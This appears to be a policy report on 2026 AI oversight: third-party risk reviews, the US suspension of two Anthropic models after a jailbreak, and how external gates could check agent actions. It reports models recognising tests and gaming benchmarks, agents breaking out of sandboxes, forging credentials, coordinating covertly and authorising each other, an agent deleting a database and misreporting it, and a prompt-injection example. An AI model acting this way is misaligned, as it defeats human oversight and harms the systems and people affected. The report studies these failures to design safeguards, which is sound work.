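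Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved. It also sometimes misread detailed instructions and made poor choices in an open-ended research task. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

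But METR did not have enough hard tasks to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It relied partly on the trend from earlier models and on a small amount of information from Anthropic. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported more generally that, by November, the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

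In October METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report, which covers the company's models as of 15 July. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as their best guess, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

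They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a reviewer who saw only that version would probably have been too optimistic.

METR based this review only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing, however, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The terms have since improved. According to a Japanese news report by Akinai Kanehiro (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff would have nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team, and that the company would not be able to veto their risk analysis.

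In November, METR reviewed another risk, that AI research done by AI would speed up dangerous progress, and saw extensive private data for the review. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Greater access may have helped METR see this, although the two reviews are hard to compare because they covered different risks.

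The reviews appeared 97 and 113 days after the date they covered. The reviewers were not working for all of that time, and Anthropic did not finish its own report until August, but a government reviewer with 30 days would still have to work much faster or settle for something closer to METR's 38 tasks.

### Models that recognise a test

Tests of behaviour are useful only if the model behaves the same way in real use. A model that recognises a test might behave well until the test is over, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

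Models have become far more capable since then, and Bengio and colleagues reported in early 2026 that they were distinguishing tests from real use more often. A model that recognises a test may still behave the same way in real use, but a reviewer who sees only good behaviour during the test can't tell whether it will.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that its alignment tests make severe unknown misalignment unlikely. If a model can recognise tests and conceal its behaviour, both claims are weaker, so a reviewer shouldn't count them as separate protections.

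Training can cause a similar problem even if a model never thinks about being tested. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them. She thinks it is too early to talk about verifying and auditing safety claims, because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI.

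Passing a review could be much weaker evidence of safety if dangerous models recognise the tests and behave well during them. Suppose 10% of the models that reach a reviewer are dangerous, and the tests catch 90% of those but wrongly fail 5% of the safe ones. A model that passes then has about a 1.2% chance of being dangerous. If half the dangerous models that would have been caught recognise the test and behave well, the tests catch only 45%. The chance that a passing model is dangerous then rises to about 6%, and the reviewer would see nothing unusual in the results.

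Running more tests would not fix this. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 randomly chosen tests, we can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 0.3% of similar cases. A model that handles a million tasks a day could still misbehave up to about 3,000 times a day. Passing a million tests would lower that limit to about three times a day, but only if the model behaved the same way on real tasks as in the tests.

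### How much proof to demand

Judging by METR's October review, Anthropic's July models would pass a legal test that required only an expert's best guess that the risk was low, but would fail one that required the developer to rule out misalignment with confidence. A legislature that creates a release gate has to choose between these standards, and the stricter one might currently block every frontier model. Russell would accept that result, while Ball would see it as a reason not to create the gate.

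An approval based on what a model can't do should also name the version it covers and expire after a set time. METR mostly trusted the July models because of their limited abilities, and that reason becomes weaker as models become more capable. Anthropic proposes risk reports every six months but accepts that they may need to be more frequent if progress speeds up.

Reviewers can gather some evidence that depends less on the model's honesty. To check protection against misuse, they can attack the filters that run outside the model, which can't act differently during a test. Misalignment is harder to check because reviewers have to judge the model itself, which might act differently when tested. A limited release would let the developer watch how the model behaves in real work and shut off access if needed. Reviewers could then allow more customers in stages.

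That approach justifies a stricter standard for open-weight models, since their developers cannot shut off access if the early results are bad. It does not cover models that companies keep for themselves. In July, Anthropic's most capable model was Model 2, which only the company could use. It was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. METR could assess Model 2's risks because Anthropic's report covered internal models, but a reviewer who examined only releases would never have seen it.

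## The June 2026 suspension of two deployed models

The US government forced two of Anthropic's models offline ten days after issuing Executive Order 14409, in which it set up a voluntary review and promised not to require licences. It used export law, which it had previously applied to AI mainly by restricting chips.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model but have different safeguards (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong filters against requests that might help a hacker. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and was available only to vetted partners for defensive security work.

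Anthropic's relations with the government were already poor. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a second dispute, over an earlier version of Mythos. Officials approved a list of 111 organisations for access, and Anthropic later told the officials it had added about 50 more. The Washington Post reported that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China, and that the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

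Then researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

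Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited a national security threat without further details. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm. Both models were offline by about 10 pm.

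### What the letter required

Lutnick had sent an is-informed letter, a private notice from the Commerce Department telling one company that it needs an export licence. Such letters take effect immediately, without the public consultation that usually comes before a new regulation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China.

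This letter was much broader and required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", a term that covers almost everyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, including Anthropic's foreign employees in California. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times.

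Americans could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were American. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that people sign up for these services with an email address, that they can easily disguise their location, and that an American could pass the models' answers on to a foreigner. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone.

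### The government's concern and Anthropic's answer

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not describe the evidence. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, gave a fuller explanation on social media. He said a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, a way to make a model do something its safeguards should block, and that this jailbreak made a cyberweapon usable. According to Sacks, Amodei refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In Axios's *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem.

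Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only minor, already known software flaws. It later tested other models on the same material, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too.

Anthropic had an incentive to play the problem down, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat these tests. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the report and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending software ordinarily ask. Anthropic had given her the report, so she was not a reviewer both sides had chosen.

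The two sides were partly arguing about different things, because Anthropic described what had got past the filters while officials worried about everything the filters still blocked. An administration official told Axios that other models were not a comparable threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On that view, even a harmless failure of the filters matters if it shows that they can fail more seriously. But Anthropic had said at the launch that some jailbreaks were inevitable, and that nobody had found one that unlocked a wide range of hacking skills. Amazon's finding, as Anthropic and Moussouris describe it, doesn't show that such a jailbreak existed.

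### How the controls ended

Anthropic's engineers went to Washington, and two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 US companies and government agencies use Mythos 5 again, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported. Anthropic's foreign employees also regained access, but Fable stayed blocked. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organizations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

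He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. The broadcaster DW reported that, in return, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to impose a licence requirement again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Users got Fable back on 1 July, nearly 19 days after losing it.

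The product changed slightly because Anthropic had trained a new filter. The filter blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic reports that government testers at CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that account is accurate, it weakens the case for the shutdown, because the old safeguards were in place on 12 June.

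### Two new readings of export law

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in certain countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two novel steps in applying these provisions to Anthropic.

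One was to treat the model itself as a controlled item. Biden's abandoned diffusion framework would have controlled some models' weights, but Commerce had never before controlled a model as such. Export rules define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, which Lutnick did not name. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests that a model's answers might count as technology if they helped someone build a controlled hacking tool. That argument would support a control on particular answers better than it supports Lutnick's, which covered the models as a whole.

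The other step was to treat remote access as an export. A Fable customer sends a question and receives an answer, but the weights never leave the servers. Commerce had told companies since 2009 that this kind of remote use was not an export.

Commerce could reply that remote access lets foreign laboratories copy much of a model's ability through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that engineers can sometimes reconstruct ordinary software's source code from its compiled version, yet the rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States expressly excludes that version. The House had also passed the Remote Access Security Act in January to put remote use under export controls, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover it.

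The letter's geographical scope was also odd, because the military intelligence regulation is about particular countries, but the letter applied to Canadians as much as to Russians. Rozenshtein nevertheless found the legal framework plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, however, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". There was also a free-speech question, because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

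Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June in federal court in Washington. It argued that no statute allowed the directive and that Congress would have to clearly authorise such a major power. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, records that Legion dropped the case once access returned. *Legion LegalTech v. United States* therefore ended without a ruling on whether the directive was lawful. The next developer to receive such a directive will face the same uncertainty, and any suspension that lasts less than three weeks may end before a court can rule.

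### The staged release of GPT-5.6

Before GPT-5.6 was public, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the model to government-approved partners because it had "Mythos-like" capability, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

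The preview began on 26 June with around 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making this the normal process, saying it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions.

On 8 July Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light. A White House official disputed this, telling Axios, "No such permission is required or granted". But *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026) reported on 9 July, the day of the public launch, that OpenAI said it had received a green light. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the company had made many changes during the talks but did not say what they were.

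| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users when the government stepped in | The public | Vetted partners | Not yet released |
| Form of the restriction | Is-informed letter | Is-informed letter | Request |
| First approved access | 1 July, general | 26 June, over 100 US organisations | 26 June, around 20 organisations |
| Time to general access | Nearly 19 days after shutdown | Not meant for the public | 13 days after preview |

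OpenAI had no legal duty to wait, so by B.'s test the request was not an external gate, but it worked like one. The Center for American Progress considers the action against Anthropic an implicit threat to every other developer, and a person familiar with the matter told Axios in June that companies "will not screw with the White House". The threat was probably not the only reason OpenAI waited, since it had been discussing the release with officials before Anthropic's models were suspended.

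### How well the suspension worked as a gate

The models went offline quickly, about a day after Jassy's call and less than five hours after the letter arrived. The licence requirement also failed closed, because access for foreigners would have stayed illegal if Commerce had never answered an application. But enforcement depended on Anthropic's compliance. Customs officers can stop a crate of chips at a port, whereas only Anthropic could switch off a model on servers it controlled or rented. A developer willing to risk prosecution could have kept its model running while officials looked for another way to stop it.

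Whether Anthropic had fair notice depends on whose account is right. If officials spent Friday morning asking it to withdraw Fable, the company had several hours to prepare and chose to argue. The White House also says it had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, over the telecommunications company. But that dispute concerned who could use Mythos and gave Anthropic little warning that a jailbreak of Fable would have the same result. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved Fable's release. A source close to the company made a weaker claim to Axios, that Anthropic had announced its plans several times and the government had not objected.

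The suspension was imprecise. A rule about foreigners cut off Americans, and a weakness in Fable's filters led to the suspension of Mythos, which already had fewer filters and was available only to vetted partners. Officials' worries about those partners might have justified removing some of them. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that a narrow jailbreak could have warranted a repair and closer monitoring, with emergency orders reserved for acute threats. Officials had no such range of legal remedies ready, but they could have asked for a repair with a longer deadline.

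Anthropic also didn't know what it had to do to get its models back. Lutnick explained how to apply for a licence but set no technical standard. On 18 June, four House members from both parties asked him what criteria he would use to lift the requirement, who would decide, and whether Commerce had tested rival models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). The terms of 30 June don't answer these questions, and a promise to deal with security risks is too vague for another developer to copy.

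The suspension hurt some of the people the government wanted to protect. The NSA was using the latest version of Mythos and was among those affected, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*. The agency had reportedly pushed for controls. Companies that were using Mythos to find flaws in their own software had to stop or use a weaker model for at least two weeks. Legion told the court that losing Fable was making its business less viable. European officials complained about depending on decisions made in Washington.

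### The harm it may have prevented

The episode shows that the US government can make a large American developer withdraw a hosted model within hours, without a law written for the purpose. It is not evidence that the government could do the same to an open-weight model that people had already downloaded, or to a foreign company outside its jurisdiction. Kimi K2.7, which according to Anthropic's tests could do what Amazon's researchers had made Fable do, remained available throughout.

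Nobody has shown that the suspension prevented an attack. Anthropic said in its 12 June *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it knew of no jailbreak that had led to a harmful result. One could still have done so later, and officials may have had secret evidence. They also had to act before anyone could know the extent of the jailbreak. A pause of two or three days to investigate would have been easy to defend, since Anthropic could switch a hosted model back on. Keeping Fable offline for almost 19 days required better evidence than the public has seen.

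Suppose the shutdown cost users $500 million and the attack officials feared would have done $50 billion of damage (both figures are invented). The shutdown would have been worth its cost if it made that attack one percentage point less likely. The reduction was probably close to zero if attackers could get the same help from other models, but it could have been much larger if Amazon's technique was a first step towards unlocking everything behind Fable's filters. Independent testers could narrow the range by trying the technique on Fable's original safeguards and on rival models, but by late July, as Rasser complained, the government had produced neither an independent validation nor a public written record.

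## Gating the actions of agents

The June suspension stopped every use of two models because of what a few people might do with them. A gatekeeper for agent actions can instead refuse one payment, or one change to a power grid, and let the agent carry on with its other work. But the gatekeeper has to make far more decisions, and it usually sees only a small part of what the agent is doing.

### One payment, step by step

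Suppose a manufacturer's agent tries to pay a supplier $400,000, and the manufacturer's bank is the gatekeeper. The agent can request the payment but has no password or key for sending the money. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, calls this credential separation. The other steps depend on this separation, because an agent that could send the money itself could skip them.

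The bank first establishes which agent is asking and which person or company it acts for, called its principal. The bank can't rely on the agent's own answer. In *AID-Guard* (2026), a design for controlling agents, the agent may propose an action, but trusted services use their own records to determine the agent's principal and the action's risk.

The bank then fixes the exact action, including the amount, the receiving account and the date. Software turns these details into a digest, a short code that changes if any detail does, and all later steps refer to this digest. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a lecture on building such systems, says that an approval must cover one exact effect and never a goal. For example, an agent with approval to "pay our suppliers" could pay almost anyone.

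The payment is then checked against the spending limits. Suppose the company's agents may spend up to $500,000 at a time and $1 million a month, and have already spent $500,000 this month. The payment is within both limits. But if two agents each requested $400,000 at the same moment, both requests could pass the check and bring the month's total to $1.3 million. The protocol in *Provable Authority* (2026) prevents this by reserving the money against both limits before it issues a permission, so only $100,000 would be left for the slower request.

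The bank now decides whether to approve the payment, using evidence such as a matching invoice. Wu, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, distinguish evidence that is unknown, missing, expired or contradictory. These labels help staff find out what went wrong, but evidence with any of them is not good enough for an approval. The bank may refer a large or unusual payment to a member of staff.

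If the answer is yes, the bank issues a single-use permission tied to the digest. In the Texas lecture's example, it expires after 15 minutes. Wu and colleagues, who work for a security company, tested a small program with 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same permission. In each of 100 trials, exactly one attempt succeeded. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) points out that an agent might still obtain a new permission for an approval it has already used, so the bank also has to mark the approval itself as used.

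Just before sending the money, the bank checks again whether anything has changed, such as the supplier's account number. If so, the agent must make a new request. When it is unclear whether a payment failed, the bank must find out what happened before it allows a retry. If a connection drops halfway through, for example, the supplier may already have the money, and a second attempt could pay it twice.

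Finally, the bank records who asked, what it approved and what actually happened. The record of what happened should come from the payment system, because an agent's account of its own work can be wrong. The Texas lecture describes an agent on the coding platform Replit that deleted a live database in July 2025, during a freeze on changes, and wrongly told the user that nobody could restore it. Companies' logs can fail too. In February 2026, OpenAI learned from customers that it had lost some audit records because of a mistake during a software migration that began the previous November.

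Even if every step works, the bank knows only that an authorised agent asked for a permitted payment. Wu and colleagues accept that their procedure can't show that the evidence is true, that the request reflects what a person wanted, or that the agent has no other route to the money. The last limitation is the most serious for a gate. *AID-Guard* requires every credential and connection that could produce the effect to pass through the gate or an equally strict check at the affected system.

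### Whom the agent acts for

Many agents log in as their user, so the bank or website can't tell that it is dealing with software. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends replacing this impersonation with delegation, in which the agent presents a credential naming both itself and the user who authorised it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) says this delegation should be authenticated, meaning that outsiders can verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that it has permission for specific actions.

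Agents also delegate to other agents. If the purchasing agent gives a helper authority to spend $20,000, the helper should never be able to pass on more than that. *Bounded Agents* (2026) lists the failure to narrow authority in this way among the main gaps in ordinary access controls. Cryptography can enforce such limits, but a person or model still has to choose a sensible one at the start. When the manufacturer cancels the purchasing agent's authority, the helper should lose its authority too, unless someone else has separately authorised it.

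Much of the necessary technology already exists. The OAuth standard, for example, lets one application use another on a person's behalf. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed adapting OAuth and related standards to agents. Its concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, covers basic questions, such as how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. By late October NIST's work had reached the second post in a series on the subject, Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

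The February paper concentrated on agents that a company runs on its own systems and left agents from untrusted outside sources for possible later work. That is a sensible start, but a bank acting as an external gatekeeper mostly deals with other companies' agents. The payments industry has gone further in handling these. *Provable Authority* describes a Google protocol in which the user signs an authorisation tied to the contents of a transaction, and a Visa protocol that lets merchants check an agent's identity.

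A verified identity doesn't show that the agent is doing what its principal wants. *AI Identity* (2026) describes the "confused deputy" problem, in which an attacker tricks a properly identified agent into misusing its powers. Someone could, for instance, hide instructions in an invoice that the purchasing agent reads. The agent would then send the bank a payment request with valid credentials. The bank can use the agent's identity to determine which limits to apply and whom to hold responsible, but it still has to judge the payment.

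### Who could be the gatekeeper

A bank is an obvious gatekeeper for payments, and a land registry could be one for property transfers. Choosing a gatekeeper for other actions is harder, and some candidates are less independent of the operator than they look.

| Gatekeeper | Outside the operator's control? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the affected system | Yes, unless the operator owns it | Sees only its own system |
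| Bank or registry | Yes | Sees only its own accounts or records |
| Cloud platform | Only if the customer can't change the rules | May lose business by refusing |
| Independent service | Only if the affected system requires its permission | The operator may choose and pay it |
| Public authority | Yes, for a private operator | Too slow for frequent decisions |

Suppose a power company's agent tries to change a setting on the company's grid. The company owns both the agent and the affected system, so it can't be the external gatekeeper. A regional grid operator could fill that role if the equipment accepted changes only with the operator's signed permission.

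Cloud platforms already sell tools for gating agents' actions. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* advises customers to enforce their own rules at a gateway that every agent request must pass through. This can protect a company from its own agent, but it doesn't protect the public from the company. The company can rewrite the rules, so by B.'s test the gateway only resembles an external gate.

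An operator could likewise ignore a refusal from an independent service unless the bank or the grid equipment also rejected any request without the service's signature. *Response to Consultation*, Erik P's submission to the Financial Stability Board, compares this kind of arrangement to using another bank's cash machine, where several independent parties each check their own condition before the cash comes out. The comparison is good, but Erik P has patent applications in related technology and gives no test results.

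### Keeping permission out of the agent's reach

The best evidence for separating agents from their permissions comes from the companies that build the agents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while taking tests of hacking skill inside sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research network. They had found a way to message each other through a shared internal service and used it to divide up the work.

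The agents obtained a key that the internal service used to sign credentials, and forged administrator credentials with it. A gate would fail in the same way if the agent could reach its signing key. The agents also accepted permission from each other. One hesitated because attacking an outside company seemed unauthorised, but another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. The message would have had no effect if the action had needed signed permission from an outside gatekeeper.

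OpenAI's findings partly weaken the case for an external gate, because they suggest that ordinary internal safeguards might have been enough. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the models' reasoning during these tests, and it says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. It also found that its usual product software and instructions can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. But OpenAI had chosen not to use these safeguards for the tests, and an operator can't choose to switch off a gate that someone else controls.

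The July break-in was one of several incidents. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had earlier used an outside site as a message board and that the company hadn't disclosed this for weeks. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covered the first reports under a new disclosure policy in September. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that four more followed in October, including two that OpenAI rated critical but had taken months to discover or disclose.

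Agents can exceed their authority without breaking any security controls. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times, and in 10 of them agents took a total of 19 unapproved actions on the live internet. Bhushan (2026) notes in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* that the sandbox worked as designed. The agents just had access to more than the testers meant them to use.

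In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA responded with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). They advise developers to give agents only the access a task needs, route network traffic through a monitored gateway, and expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses. The practices are voluntary and developers run the controls themselves, so the practices are not an external gate.

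These incidents show that capable agents can defeat controls within their reach, but they are much weaker evidence that an external gate would stop such agents. If a gatekeeper at Hugging Face had required fresh permission for every sensitive action, the leaked passwords that the agents found could have been useless to them. But the agents also exploited previously unknown software flaws, and a flaw in the gate or in a system behind it might have let them through.

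### Sorting actions by reversibility and scale

No one could run the full procedure for every action an agent takes, and most actions don't need it. The Texas lecture sorts actions into five tiers.

| Tier | Example | Usual control |
|---|---|---|
| Observing | Reading logs | Automatic, with limited access |
| Local and reversible | Editing a working copy | Automatic, with a record of changes |
| Shared and reversible | Drafting a change for colleagues | Notify someone |
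| External and consequential | Sending email, publishing grades | A person approves the exact action |
| Irreversible or destructive | Deleting data | Two people approve, or an emergency procedure |

AWS uses three tiers: the agent acts freely, notifies someone, or waits for approval. Both schemes are mainly for organisations controlling their own agents. A law requiring outside approval would need to cover only part of the top two tiers in the table, because a company's mistakes with its own files mostly harm the company itself.

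Scale can move an action up a tier. Changing one home's heating setting is trivial and easy to undo, but changing a million at once could destabilise a power grid before anyone reversed the change. The action's target matters too. Reading is in the lowest tier, but if an agent reads a confidential file and then publishes it, nobody can undo the disclosure. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute about military systems, argues that the same action should need different authority depending on its target. Under any scheme, the agent shouldn't choose the tier for its own actions.

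The tier also affects what should happen when the gatekeeper doesn't answer. Erik P proposes blocking financial and irreversible actions but letting low-impact ones proceed on a recent approval until it expires. For machinery, he suggests disabling powerful movements while keeping the sensors on, because a sudden shutdown can itself be dangerous. On a power grid, refusing a change leaves the old setting in place, which is usually safe but not if a line is overloading. The grid's gatekeeper could approve a short list of emergency actions in advance, each with strict limits, and require individual approval for everything else.

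### Harmless steps that add up to a forbidden result

Suppose a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent reads a document with an attacker's hidden instructions, copies the full invoices into a file, and asks to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor and allowed the agent to send email, so the request looks fine. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, use this example to show that only someone who knows where the file came from can see the violation.

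Checking each request more carefully won't prevent violations that arise from a combination of harmless actions. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) considers an agent that may change a program or redirect its users' traffic, but may not expose users to unreviewed code. Either change is harmless alone, but once the agent has changed the program, it must not redirect traffic until someone has reviewed the code. A gate that keeps no history receives the same redirect request whether or not the agent has already changed the program, so it must give the same answer in both cases, and will either allow the violation or block legitimate work.

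A gate therefore has to record running totals, who has gained access to what, which reviews are outstanding, and where each file's contents came from. For money, the ledger in *AGATE* (2026) stores a limit for each action, a limit for the total, an expiry date and a maximum number of uses. For data, Hossain and colleagues' monitor labels every new file with the origins of everything the agent used to make it. This is deliberately cautious, because the agent may not have copied anything sensitive, but after a long task nearly every file could carry a sensitive label.

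The history helps the monitor catch many more violations. In tests on 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, the full monitor caught 69, compared with 16 without the record of cumulative effects and 48 without the links between files. When the monitor also controlled whether actions went ahead, the number of attack runs that ended in harm fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for another. Both agents used small open models, far weaker than the ones that broke into Hugging Face. The monitor also did worse against attacks adapted to it, catching 60 of the 80.

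It also needed nearly complete records. With incomplete ones it caught only 51 of the 80, and blocking uncertain cases cut the share of legitimate tasks that one agent finished to 77%. An external gatekeeper will often have incomplete records. A bank, for example, sees a payment but not the emails that led to it. The operator can see the whole sequence, so one compromise is for it to track the history and send the gatekeeper signed evidence. But then the gatekeeper has to trust records that the operator could falsify.

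### Ten million actions a day

Suppose agents send 10 million actions a day through a gate, and 10 of them are harmful. An automatic checker catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would raise about 100,000 false alarms a day, and only about one alarm in 10,500 would be real. Reviewing the alarms at two minutes each would take about 3,300 hours, a full day's work for more than 400 staff.

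Now suppose the gate covers only the 10,000 most consequential actions, and these include 9 of the 10 harmful ones.

| | All actions | Most consequential only |
|---|---|---|
| Actions checked | 10 million | 10,000 |
| Harmful actions caught, on average | 9.5 | 8.6 |
| False alarms | About 100,000 | About 100 |
| Daily review time | About 3,300 hours | About 3.3 hours |
| Alarms that are real | 1 in 10,500 | 1 in 13 |

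The narrower gate misses about one more harmful action a day but cuts the work by a factor of 1,000. That is a good trade unless the extra missed action is catastrophic. The result depends on the 10,000 gated actions including most of the harmful ones. If attackers split their actions into small steps and only 4 of the 10 harmful actions fall inside the gate, it will catch at most 4 a day, however good the checker is. Running totals and file histories would help here too.

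The assumed 1% false alarm rate may also be too low. Hossain and colleagues' monitor raised false alerts in 5 of 120 harmless cases, or about 4%. At that rate, the narrow gate would produce about 400 false alarms a day, and a few people could still do the 14 hours of review. The wide gate would require about 14,000 hours of review a day.

A reviewer may also approve a harmful action that the gate catches. In an experiment with 80 volunteers, Hossain and colleagues found that people shown an ordinary approval prompt approved 55% of unsafe requests. The rate was 33% with the full history in time order and 24% with the relevant history linked to the request, though the difference between these two could be chance. If reviewers at the narrow gate did as well as the group shown linked history, they would stop about 6.5 of the 8.6 harmful actions. With the ordinary prompt, they would stop about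 4. The group shown linked history also refused 14% of legitimate requests, and at that rate the gate would wrongly block about 14 actions a day.

### Delay, outages, surveillance and habit

Automatic checks add little delay. Hossain and colleagues' monitor took a median of 24 milliseconds, and Uchibeke (2026) measured 53 milliseconds for his own company's system in *Before the Tool Call*. At either speed, 1,000 checks would take less than a minute. Human review is far slower. The volunteers with linked histories took a median of 33 seconds per decision, so 1,000 decisions would take more than nine hours even if a reviewer were always ready. This is another reason to send only a few actions to human reviewers.

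Outages cause more trouble for a gate that fails closed. A gatekeeper that is available 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. If an action needs permission from three such gatekeepers and their outages never overlap, it is blocked for about 26 hours a year. Access controls can also fail by allowing what they should block. According to IsDown's *Outage in OpenAI* (2025), a fault lasting about 21 hours in October 2025 made some features disappear for OpenAI's business and education customers and switched on others that administrators had turned off.

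A service that approved all of someone's agent actions could also learn whom they pay, what they read and whom they write to. B. recommends keeping raw content out of the records, and Erik P would store digests instead of the details. This protects the stored records, but a gatekeeper can't tell from a digest whether a file contains full invoices or only totals. To check for cumulative harm, a gatekeeper needs the same information that privacy rules would withhold. It is safer to give each gatekeeper a partial view for ordinary actions and require the full history only for the few that could do serious damage.

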